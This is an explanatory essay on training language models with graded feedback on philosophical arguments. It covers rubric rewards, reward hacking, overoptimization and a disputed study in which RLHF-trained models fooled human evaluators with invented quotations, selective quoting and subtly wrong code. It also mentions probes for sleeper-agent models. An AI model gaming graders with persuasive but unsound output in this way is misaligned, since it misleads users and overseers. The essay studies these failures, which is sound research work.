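# Training AI on graded philosophy: does it produce better arguments or more persuasive ones?

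## What is being trained, and what counts as sophistry?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, a grader scores it, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of writing more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a known answer or a test of the code. Philosophy has few such checks. Whether people could have free will if earlier events fix every later one is a conceptual question, one with no accessible answer key or agreed method, although arguments can still make progress on it. A developer who wants a model to improve at such questions has to score its arguments by how good they seem to a person or another model, and a bad argument can seem good. Training on those scores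 might therefore improve the model's arguments, or it might only make them more persuasive.

### The training loop

One round of training starts with a prompt, such as "Do people have free will?". The writer model (the model under training) produces several drafts, which differ because the model picks each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random. A grader, which may be a person or a program, then scores every draft. The grader whose scores drive the training is called the training grader. In an experiment on medical and scientific questions, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (*Rubrics as Rewards*, 2025) drew 16 drafts for each prompt and used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score them. In the last step, the update, the training program slightly changes the numbers inside the writer model. Training then moves on to the next batch of prompts.

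Gunjal and colleagues used an update rule called group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The rule compares each draft with the other drafts for the same prompt:

advantage = (score of the draft − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four drafts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the fourth draft's wording more likely and the first draft's less likely. A cap limits how far one step can move the model, and there is usually a penalty for moving far from an earlier version of it.

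The advantages would have been exactly the same if the four scores had been 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41, so a grader's faint preference can change the model as much as a strong one, provided it is consistent. The score also applies to the whole draft, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that every token in a draft receives the same value. If an essay with nine careful paragraphs and one false premise beats its rivals, training reinforces the false premise as much as the rest of the essay.

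### Where the scores come from

Human raters are the most direct source of scores, but a training run can need scores for hundreds of thousands of drafts, far more than people can read carefully. Developers therefore often collect a smaller set of human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and score the drafts. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models need many such comparisons and tend to rely on surface features, such as an answer's length and formatting quirks.

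A third source is a model grader, a language model that receives the draft and instructions for scoring it. The instructions can be as simple as "rate this from 1 to 10", or they can include a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), published work on rubric training usually uses a single model as the grader during training, so the scores reflect one model's judgments instead of a panel's.

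By contrast, the usual checkable reward, as given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. Bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess also earns 1, but eloquence cannot make a wrong answer earn it. Some philosophical questions can be checked this way, such as whether a formal proof is valid or whether Hume wrote a given sentence, but most of the questions people read philosophy for cannot.

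Rubrics are the main attempt to bring some of that discipline to subjects without an answer key, and they helped in medicine and science. Compared with training on a bare 1-to-10 rating, Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more reassuring because the science test has an answer key, whereas GPT-4o-mini scored both the training drafts and the HealthBench answers.

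It is doubtful how far this carries over to philosophy, because a language model wrote most of the rubrics in that experiment using a trusted reference answer. In a comparison on HealthBench, rubrics written with reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them. Human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, so a philosopher could write the criteria instead. But the physicians who wrote those rubrics could draw on a good deal of settled medicine.

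### A rubric reward, worked through

The basic formula for a rubric reward is short. Each criterion has a weight, the grader marks it as met or not met, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues used between 7 and 20 criteria per prompt. Three are enough to show the arithmetic for an essay on free will:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader's mark |
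|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the stated premises | 3 | met |
| The essay answers the strongest objection to its view | 2 | not met |
| The prose is clear | 1 | met |

The reward is (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or about 0.67. Now suppose that the essay, once the examples and the graceful transitions are gone, rests on this argument:

1. Any choice that nobody could have predicted is free.
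2. Nobody could have predicted any human choice.
3. Therefore every human choice is free.

The second premise is false, because anyone whose colleague has ordered the same lunch for ten years can predict tomorrow's order. But the conclusion follows from the premises and the prose may well be clear, so the grader has made no mistake. An essay with true premises and the same marks would also earn 4/6, and the update would treat the two as equally good.

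The obvious repair is to penalise false premises. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that allows this. A criterion with negative weight describes a fault, and a draft that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight. For example, "relies on a false premise" could be added to the free-will rubric with weight −2. If the grader catches the false premise, the essay's reward drops to 4/8. If the grader misses it, the essay gets 6/8, the same as the essay without the false premise.

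With the second premise a competent grader should manage. The first premise is harder. Whether unpredictability is enough to make a choice free is just the sort of thing philosophers disagree about, and a grader who has to mark it true or false will either take a side or go by how plausible it sounds. (Rubric grading has other weak points, some of which have nothing to do with philosophy.)

### Valid, sound and persuasive

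The lunch-order argument is valid but unsound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. The same entry notes that an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Every human choice may be free for some other reason. So a grader who knew the right answer to the free-will question still could not tell from an essay's conclusion alone whether the essay had argued well.

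Much philosophical argument isn't deductive. It relies on analogies, imagined cases or inference to the best explanation, and its premises give only what Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* calls some grounds for the conclusion. An argument therefore counts as sound here if its premises are true and support its conclusion, even if they don't guarantee it. An argument that assumes its conclusion doesn't support it in this sense, because it gives nobody a reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* observes that such arguments are still valid, since a claim always follows from itself.

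Persuasiveness is a text's power to win a reader's or grader's agreement, so, unlike soundness, it varies with the reader. The lunch-order argument is unsound, but someone who has never thought about prediction may find it compelling, while a philosopher of action will probably reject it at the first line.

### Sophistry

The word "sophistry" comes from the sophists, professional teachers who toured the Greek cities in the fifth century BCE and charged fees for instruction in public speaking and the successful conduct of life. Their teaching was useful in democratic Athens, where influence depended on persuading an assembly or a jury. The classic charge against them is in Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's 1925 translation), where Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that, before an ignorant crowd, an orator will be more convincing about health than a doctor. Socrates concludes that the orator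 doesn't need to know the truth of the matter, only "some device of persuasion" that makes him appear to know better than the experts. Plato was hostile to the sophists, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) credits them with real contributions to ethics, logic and the study of language. It holds that the modern picture of the sophist as a dishonest trickster considerably distorts the history.

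In modern use, "sophistry" usually implies that the speaker knows he is misleading people. The definition in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) requires the persuader to know that the argument is, or may well be, invalid or based on false premises. This definition fits a propagandist but fits a training loop poorly, because the loop can produce the same kind of writing even when the developer wants good essays, the grader marks in good faith, and the update only reinforces whatever scored well. It is also unclear whether a language model has the relevant kind of intentions.

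Sophistry is better defined here by its effect, as writing that wins more approval than its soundness warrants, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Machine-learning researchers call the unintended kind "U-Sophistry". This definition is close to the Stanford Encyclopedia's working definition of a fallacy, an argument that seems better than it is. The approval a text warrants can be defined as the approval it would keep from a competent reader who had checked every premise and every step. A drawback of this definition is that an earnest student's specious essay also counts as sophistry, which makes the word a much weaker accusation.

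Sophistry differs from lying, since a liar asserts what he believes to be false. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters to AI. The liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while the bullshitter is indifferent to it. Sophistry by effect requires neither attitude, and a sophistical essay can consist entirely of true sentences that fail to support its conclusion.

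Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, or siding with them because they are the ones asking. Its telltale sign is an answer that changes with the asker's stated opinion. A sophistical essay, by contrast, may persuade readers of a view they opposed. The two overlap when a grader with a firm view on free will gives high marks to weak essays that defend it.

Honest error is the hardest thing to distinguish from sophistry, because one essay is seldom enough to tell them apart. An essay that credits Kant with one of Hume's arguments gains nothing from the mistake if the right name would have earned the same score. The false premise about prediction does help its essay if it makes a weak case look conclusive and the grader rewards the essay for it. Across many essays, errors suggest sophistry if they occur mostly where they raise the score, and ordinary ignorance if they occur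 regardless of it.

### What would show a drift

A model drifts toward sophistry when approval of its arguments rises during training while their soundness stays level or falls. Detecting this requires measuring approval and soundness separately, before and after training, on the same prompts. Suppose the training grader's average score on a hundred free-will essays rises from 0.55 to 0.75. If expert readers find a sound argument in 40 of the essays before training and 60 after it, the model has probably learned some philosophy. If they find 40 before training and 40 or fewer after it, the model has drifted. A high rate of unsound essays after training is weak evidence of drift by itself, since the rate may have been just as high before.

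Rising approval alone doesn't prove much either. Protagoras, the best known of the sophists, reportedly claimed to make the weaker argument the stronger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia defends this claim with an imaginary theft trial in which several eyewitnesses identify a man named Leon as the thief. The defence then shows that Leon has an identical twin, a known thief who was nearby at the time. The weaker case has become the stronger one because the evidence for it improved.

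Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar experiment on medical and scientific questions. One model was the training grader, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies was the reference grader, used only to check the results. Both applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between their scores came from the grading. The researchers treat the panel as a better reference, but not as the truth. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

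A philosophical version could copy most of that design with two changes. The reference grader would have to judge the premises and steps themselves, because if both graders share a rubric that doesn't cover false premises, both will give them full marks. Experimenters would also have to show that the panel's verdicts on philosophical arguments can be trusted. Human judgment is a less reliable standard here, since competent philosophers disagree about premises like the first one in the lunch-order argument. Experimenters could avoid part of this problem by counting only faults that both sides of a dispute would concede, such as a false factual claim, a key word that changes its meaning halfway through, or a conclusion that does not follow. That count would miss subtler failures, so finding no increase in it would not rule out a drift.

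## How can a higher grade come with a worse argument?

A grader's score for an essay reflects other things besides the quality of its argument. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a model grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + grader bias + noise

The bias term covers anything other than quality that the grader consistently favours, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is chance variation, like the difference between two gradings of the same essay. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term during training while average true quality stays level or falls. If true quality means soundness, reward hacking is a drift toward sophistry.

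The update depends only on the total grade, so training raises whichever part of it is easiest to raise, and a confident tone is usually easier to produce than a new answer to an old objection. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts about free will that all rest on the same false premise, but a few are better written. No draft has a better argument to reinforce, so the update can only reinforce the better writing. Noise matters less in training because nothing in the text predicts it and it mostly averages out over thousands of drafts.

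*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that used a model to identify defects. After a change to the model's prompt, 80.0% of its explanations passed a model grader, up from 23.1%. The new prompt had made the model adopt the grader's preferred vocabulary, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

Some scoring errors are harmless. Wahi points out that if a grader adds the same constant to every essay's score, the ranking of the essays doesn't change. A bias that changes the ranking can be harmful, but not necessarily.

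### The best of sixteen drafts

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates this. One writer model's drafts on a single prompt vary in soundness, T, and polish, P. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader detects soundness only dimly and likes polish a great deal:

score = 0.3T + 0.9P + noise

The noise has variance 0.1 and is unrelated to T and P. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, here 16. Because the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

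If soundness and polish are unrelated, the score's variance is 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.1 = 1. On average, the winner then has 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 more soundness than a typical draft and 0.9 × 1.77 = 1.59 more polish. A draft with a soundness of 0.53 is sounder than about 70% of the model's drafts, so choosing by the grader's scores has improved the argument even though the grader is badly biased.

However, the score exaggerates the improvement. Of the 1.77-point rise, polish accounts for 1.43 points, soundness for 0.16 and lucky noise for 0.18. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this exaggeration to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

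Suppose instead that soundness and polish have a correlation of −0.5, because an essay that admits where its argument is weak reads less smoothly. Picking the highest-graded of 16 drafts now raises polish by 1.55 and lowers soundness by 0.31. That puts the winner at about the 38th percentile for soundness, so picking a draft at random would give a sounder argument on average.

Whether soundness rises or falls depends on its covariance with the score. With ρ for the correlation between soundness and polish,

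covariance of T and score = 0.3 + 0.9ρ

and the average change in T is this covariance, divided by the standard deviation of the score, times 1.77. At ρ = −0.5 that is −0.15 ÷ 0.854 × 1.77 = −0.31. The covariance is negative, and soundness falls, whenever ρ is below −0.3/0.9, or about −0.33.

| Correlation of soundness and polish | Change in soundness | Change in polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.18 | +1.65 |
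| 0 | +0.53 | +1.59 |
| −0.33 | 0 | +1.56 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 | +1.55 |

The winning score is 1.77 standard deviations above average in every row, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell the first row from the last.

So a biased grader makes arguments worse only if polish trades off strongly enough against soundness. If the grader gives soundness weight a and polish weight b, soundness falls only when the correlation between soundness and polish is below −a/b. A correlation can't be below −1, so in this model a grader that gives soundness at least as much weight as polish never lowers soundness.

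There are reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation in philosophy, and none of the experiments below measured it for philosophical essays. Good philosophers often write clearly, but that is a correlation across writers, some of whom are simply better at everything. Training compares drafts by the same model on the same prompt, where differences in ability mostly disappear and the marks lost by adding a caveat are easier to see. A length limit would make the trade-off sharper, because every sentence used for an objection leaves one fewer for the case in favour. On the other hand, a draft in which the model has lost track of its argument will probably be both unsound and unpleasant to read.

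The model also assumes that the grader's errors are equally large for good and bad drafts. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that without this assumption, selection can go wrong even when the errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality. As the number of drafts grows, the winner's quality approaches the level at which the errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, selecting from many drafts does worse than picking one at random. Philosophy could plausibly fit this pattern. Some unsound essays are obvious nonsense and others are impressive, while careful essays may all get respectable marks. The grader would then give careful essays higher scores on average but still give its highest score to an impressive unsound one.

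### Selecting drafts and training on them

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the writer model, so it can return only what the model already writes. A rhetorical trick that appears in one draft in 10,000 has about a 0.16% chance of appearing in a set of 16. Training changes the model, and each round starts from the model the last round produced. With 16 drafts for each of 1,000 prompts, the trick would appear once or twice. If it scores well, the update makes it slightly more common, so later rounds contain more copies to reinforce, and a trick that was too rare for best-of-n to find can become common.

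The correlation between soundness and polish can also change during training. At the start, the worst drafts may be both confused and badly written, so removing them improves both qualities. Once they are gone, the easiest way to gain polish may be to drop the caveats. The correlation would then go from positive to below −0.33, so soundness would rise at first and then fall.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

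Goodhart's law is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A small model served as the training grader and the large one as the reference grader.

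When the researchers selected answers or trained a model to get higher scores from the small grader, those scores kept rising. The large grader's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell. The researchers called this overoptimization.

They plotted the scores against how far the answers had moved from the starting model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: draw drafts from the new model, work out how much likelier each one is under the new model than under the old, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves to the change in the reference score:

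best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization counteracts that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 drafts. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. β was smaller for larger training graders. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but reached a somewhat higher peak.

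The sixteen-draft model cannot produce such a peak, because adding drafts only moves soundness further in the direction it was already going. Gao and colleagues note that if the score is normally distributed quality plus independent normal noise, quality must keep rising with the score. They attribute most of the fall to a relationship that holds for ordinary answers but not for extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may be better up to a point, and a reward model trained only on answers of ordinary length may keep rewarding length beyond that point. Similarly, an essay on free will that considers two objections is probably better than one that considers none, but a grader could still give credit for a ninth objection that doesn't improve the essay.

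Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, stronger selection can make true quality rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. They also study a softer version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring drafts without always taking the top one. Its turning point comes where the covariance between true quality and the score's rank is zero, a more general form of the condition from the sixteen-draft model.

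### What later work has changed

The same pattern has since appeared with other methods and graders. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the writer directly on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits this method when GPT-4's preferences are the reference. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds overoptimization in reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences, and selection.

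Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with language models as graders, which is closer to how a developer would probably train on philosophy. The reference grader was gpt-oss-120b, and the training graders were smaller models trained on its scores. When the training graders scored without reasoning first, their scores rose but the reference grader's scores eventually fell. When they reasoned before scoring, the reference grader's scores were high, but partly because the outputs misled it too.

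Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference grader, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity increases by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested. They also found that optimising against a reward model behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws with imperfect information, which gives some support to the sixteen-draft model as a rough picture.

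The finding is discouraging for philosophy in one respect, since expert comparisons of philosophical essays are scarce. More data would also help only if the people comparing the essays could recognise sound arguments. If they preferred polished writing to sound arguments, a larger dataset would train the reward model to match that preference more accurately.

Gui and colleagues provide the main evidence that decline is not inevitable. They proved that best-of-n can get worse with more drafts only if average true quality falls somewhere as the score rises, and a fall near the top scores matters most when there are many drafts. They then examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six pairings, all in programming. The other tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following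 instructions.

This is good news for reward models, but all of those tasks had answers that a program could check, and a training run involves far more than 32 drafts. Their analysis also casts doubt on the common practice of vetting graders by how often they agree with experts on ordinary essays. With 64 drafts, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1% of the model's output about half the time. A grader could agree with philosophers on nearly all ordinary essays and still be wrong about the few that would be selected.

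Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect cases in which the labels differed from what people really wanted, because their reference grader defined quality. This limitation matters more for philosophy than for most subjects. If both the small grader and the large reference grader had scored a specious argument highly, the curve would have shown an improvement.

### The penalty for moving away

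Developers often try to prevent overoptimization with a penalty on distance from the starting model. Training then maximises

average score − w × KL divergence

where w is a weight the developer chooses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain the reasoning: a reward model is most reliable on text like the text it learned from, so the writer should stay close to that.

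The penalty is larger for behaviour that is rarer in the starting model. If half of the starting model's drafts contain a flourish, putting it in every draft while changing nothing else adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. If only 1% of drafts contain it, the same change adds log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the argument is sound. A brilliant objection that the starting model almost never raises is penalised as much as an equally rare trick, while a bad habit that is already common can spread to every draft with little penalty.

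In the sixteen-draft model with a correlation of −0.5, the best model under the penalty has average polish of 0.75/w and average soundness of −0.15/w. Doubling w halves both the loss of soundness and the gain in polish. No value of w turns the loss into a gain, because the penalty controls how far the model moves but doesn't change the direction set by the score.

Gao and colleagues found much the same in practice. At a given distance from the starting model, the reference score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and later results conflict. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because they had not found that it improved performance. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann,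 Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty prevented the worst reward hacking in mathematics with a model grader. Their own method, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the model sharply alter the score, did better. They also note that the penalty slows learning and that some recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when a grader's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls only slowly as its size grows. A model can then get a very high average score by producing a few absurdly overrated drafts, with almost no increase in KL divergence and without getting any better. A rubric reward between 0 and 1 rules out this failure because no draft can get an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty works when errors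 are light-tailed, but that proof assumes the errors are independent of quality. They say this assumption seems to be false in practice, and it would certainly be false for a grader that gave essays higher scores when their caveats were removed.

Even a penalty that works has to be set at the right strength. If it is too strong, the model barely improves, and if it is too weak, training can continue past the point where true quality peaks. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but this doesn't give an exact stopping point. To find the peak, a developer has to measure true quality during training, which for philosophical essays requires a grader who can recognise a sound argument.

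## Does training on feedback make models convincing without making them correct?

Reading comprehension and programming have answer keys, so experimenters can compare how often people approve of a model's output with how often it is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, people approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The term "U-Sophistry" comes from this experiment. Another team later found faults in the training set-up that may account for much of the effect, and the two teams disagree about what the result means.

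### The experiment

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset based on passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, where each problem has 34 tests on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Both writer models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

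The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit prompts and choose between two models' answers. For programming there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 for any other. This rule predicted human verdicts better than full correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

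Human evaluators then judged the outputs. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

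| Task and training grader | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows increases of 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though people usually cite them as percentages. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases. The column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't explain the increases. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

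Carelessness doesn't explain the higher error rate either. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every version, so the higher averages weren't due to a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

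Wen and colleagues also trained models on the answer key itself. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and wrong outputs fooled people much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. So the problem came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. With the answer key, the reading model's reward depended only on which answer it chose, so its arguments were unconvincing and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. A developer can't copy this control for an essay on free will, because there is no answer key.

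### How the outputs misled people

The reading model invented evidence even before training, sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but after training its inventions were more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed, citing the figures as a reason. In other cases the model selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, which is harder to catch because the quoted words do appear there.

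Some of the changes would be improvements in most essays. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. After training, it defended the same answer throughout, so hurried evaluators lost one of the signs they had used to recognise a bad argument. It also made fewer obvious errors about cause and effect, but still made subtle ones.

Training changed the programs in a similar way. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though neither the evaluator nor those tests were used in training. In one example, the evaluator rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but accepted the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on their tests instead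 of following the logic.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect such outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a text. They tried to improve the method and searched over many settings, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing. Earlier researchers had more success using probes on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Given one flawed program and one good one, their probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time.

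Perhaps this is because the sleeper agent has a distinct mode for writing bad code, which a probe can recognise. A model that has simply learned what evaluators approve of may write the same way whether it is right or wrong. It would then mislead readers without any hidden intention for a probe to find.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reran the Chatbot Arena version of Wen and colleagues' reading task. As in the original experiment, the training reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat. But each of their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

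A possible explanation is that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the writer's argument, but no part of the story.

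So the writer usually couldn't know the right answer, and the grader couldn't check it. Accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, roughly what guessing would give. In terms of the sixteen-draft model, the grader put almost no weight on correctness, so training could improve little except how good the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions any of this. This is slightly overstated, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the writer's inputs, even though the writer received part of it, so hardly any reader could have spotted the problem there.

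### What the rerun can and cannot show

In their own version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the writer and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which could not process texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also had the writer reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions. To test how much access to the full story mattered, they then ran an ablation that undid only that change, keeping the new model and instructions but again withholding the full story.

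| Run | Story | Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, reproduced | Cut short for the writer, absent for the grader | Rose | Fell somewhat |
| New model and instructions | Cut short for the writer, absent for the grader | Rose | Stayed near chance |
| New model and instructions | Complete for both | Rose | 49% → 72% |

Training on a general reward model greatly improved the writer's accuracy with the complete stories, but hardly improved it in the ablation without them. The improvement with the stories is the best evidence in the dispute that feedback can improve answers when the grader can check them.

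Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their ablation doesn't fully support this. The information was still missing in the ablation, yet no reward hacking occurred by their own definition. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have stopped the fall in accuracy. They did not test these two changes separately. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they were working on a tight academic budget.

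Their definition also requires accuracy to fall, but a model can drift toward sophistry without becoming less accurate. In the ablation, the training reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, so the new model still drifted by its training grader's scores. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so we don't know whether it would also have fooled people.

They also reran only one of the three versions. The version with the task-specific reward model has the same weakness, because that model also lacked the story. The programming result holds up better, despite the small number of evaluators. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and the two-test reward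 resembled how people checked programs.

### The reply

In a response published with the critique, Wen's team said that the limited information was deliberate, because the reward model was meant to simulate real graders, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. The team still considers the deception unintended because it neither instructed the models to deceive people nor rewarded them for it, but it accepts that intention is a matter of degree. It also defended the shortened stories as realistic, because popular training software often truncates inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

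The reply's point about graders has some force, since an ordinary reader needs about fifteen minutes to read 5,000 tokens and the evaluators had three. But a person in a hurry can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. A grader of philosophical essays may also have nowhere to look up the answer. The reply is less convincing about the model that writes the answers. The graders' lack of time doesn't justify hiding the story from that model, and the original paper had presented its training as standard practice.

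Despite the dispute, people who had the passage in front of them did accept far more wrong answers from the model after its training. Chandna and colleagues also agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about how often ordinary training makes models do so, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large. For philosophy, the experiment is best read as a demonstration of what can happen when a grader has almost no access to the truth, not as an estimate of what will happen with a competent grader.

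### Preferred explanations and better decisions

A more recent experiment with a less contested design measured preference and accuracy separately. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether short online posts were written by a person or by AI. Beside each post, a model listed features to look for without giving a verdict. The researchers collected 18,891 human choices between pairs of these explanations, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model. People preferred the resulting explanations over those from commercial models without this training 62.2% of the time.

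A different group of 1,277 people then made the judgments, each with one randomly assigned type of explanation.

| What the reader saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The post alone | 50.2% |
| Explanations from Qwen before training | 51.2% |
| Explanations from Qwen trained on preferences | 54.0% |
| Explanations from Qwen trained on readers' decisions | 63.8% |

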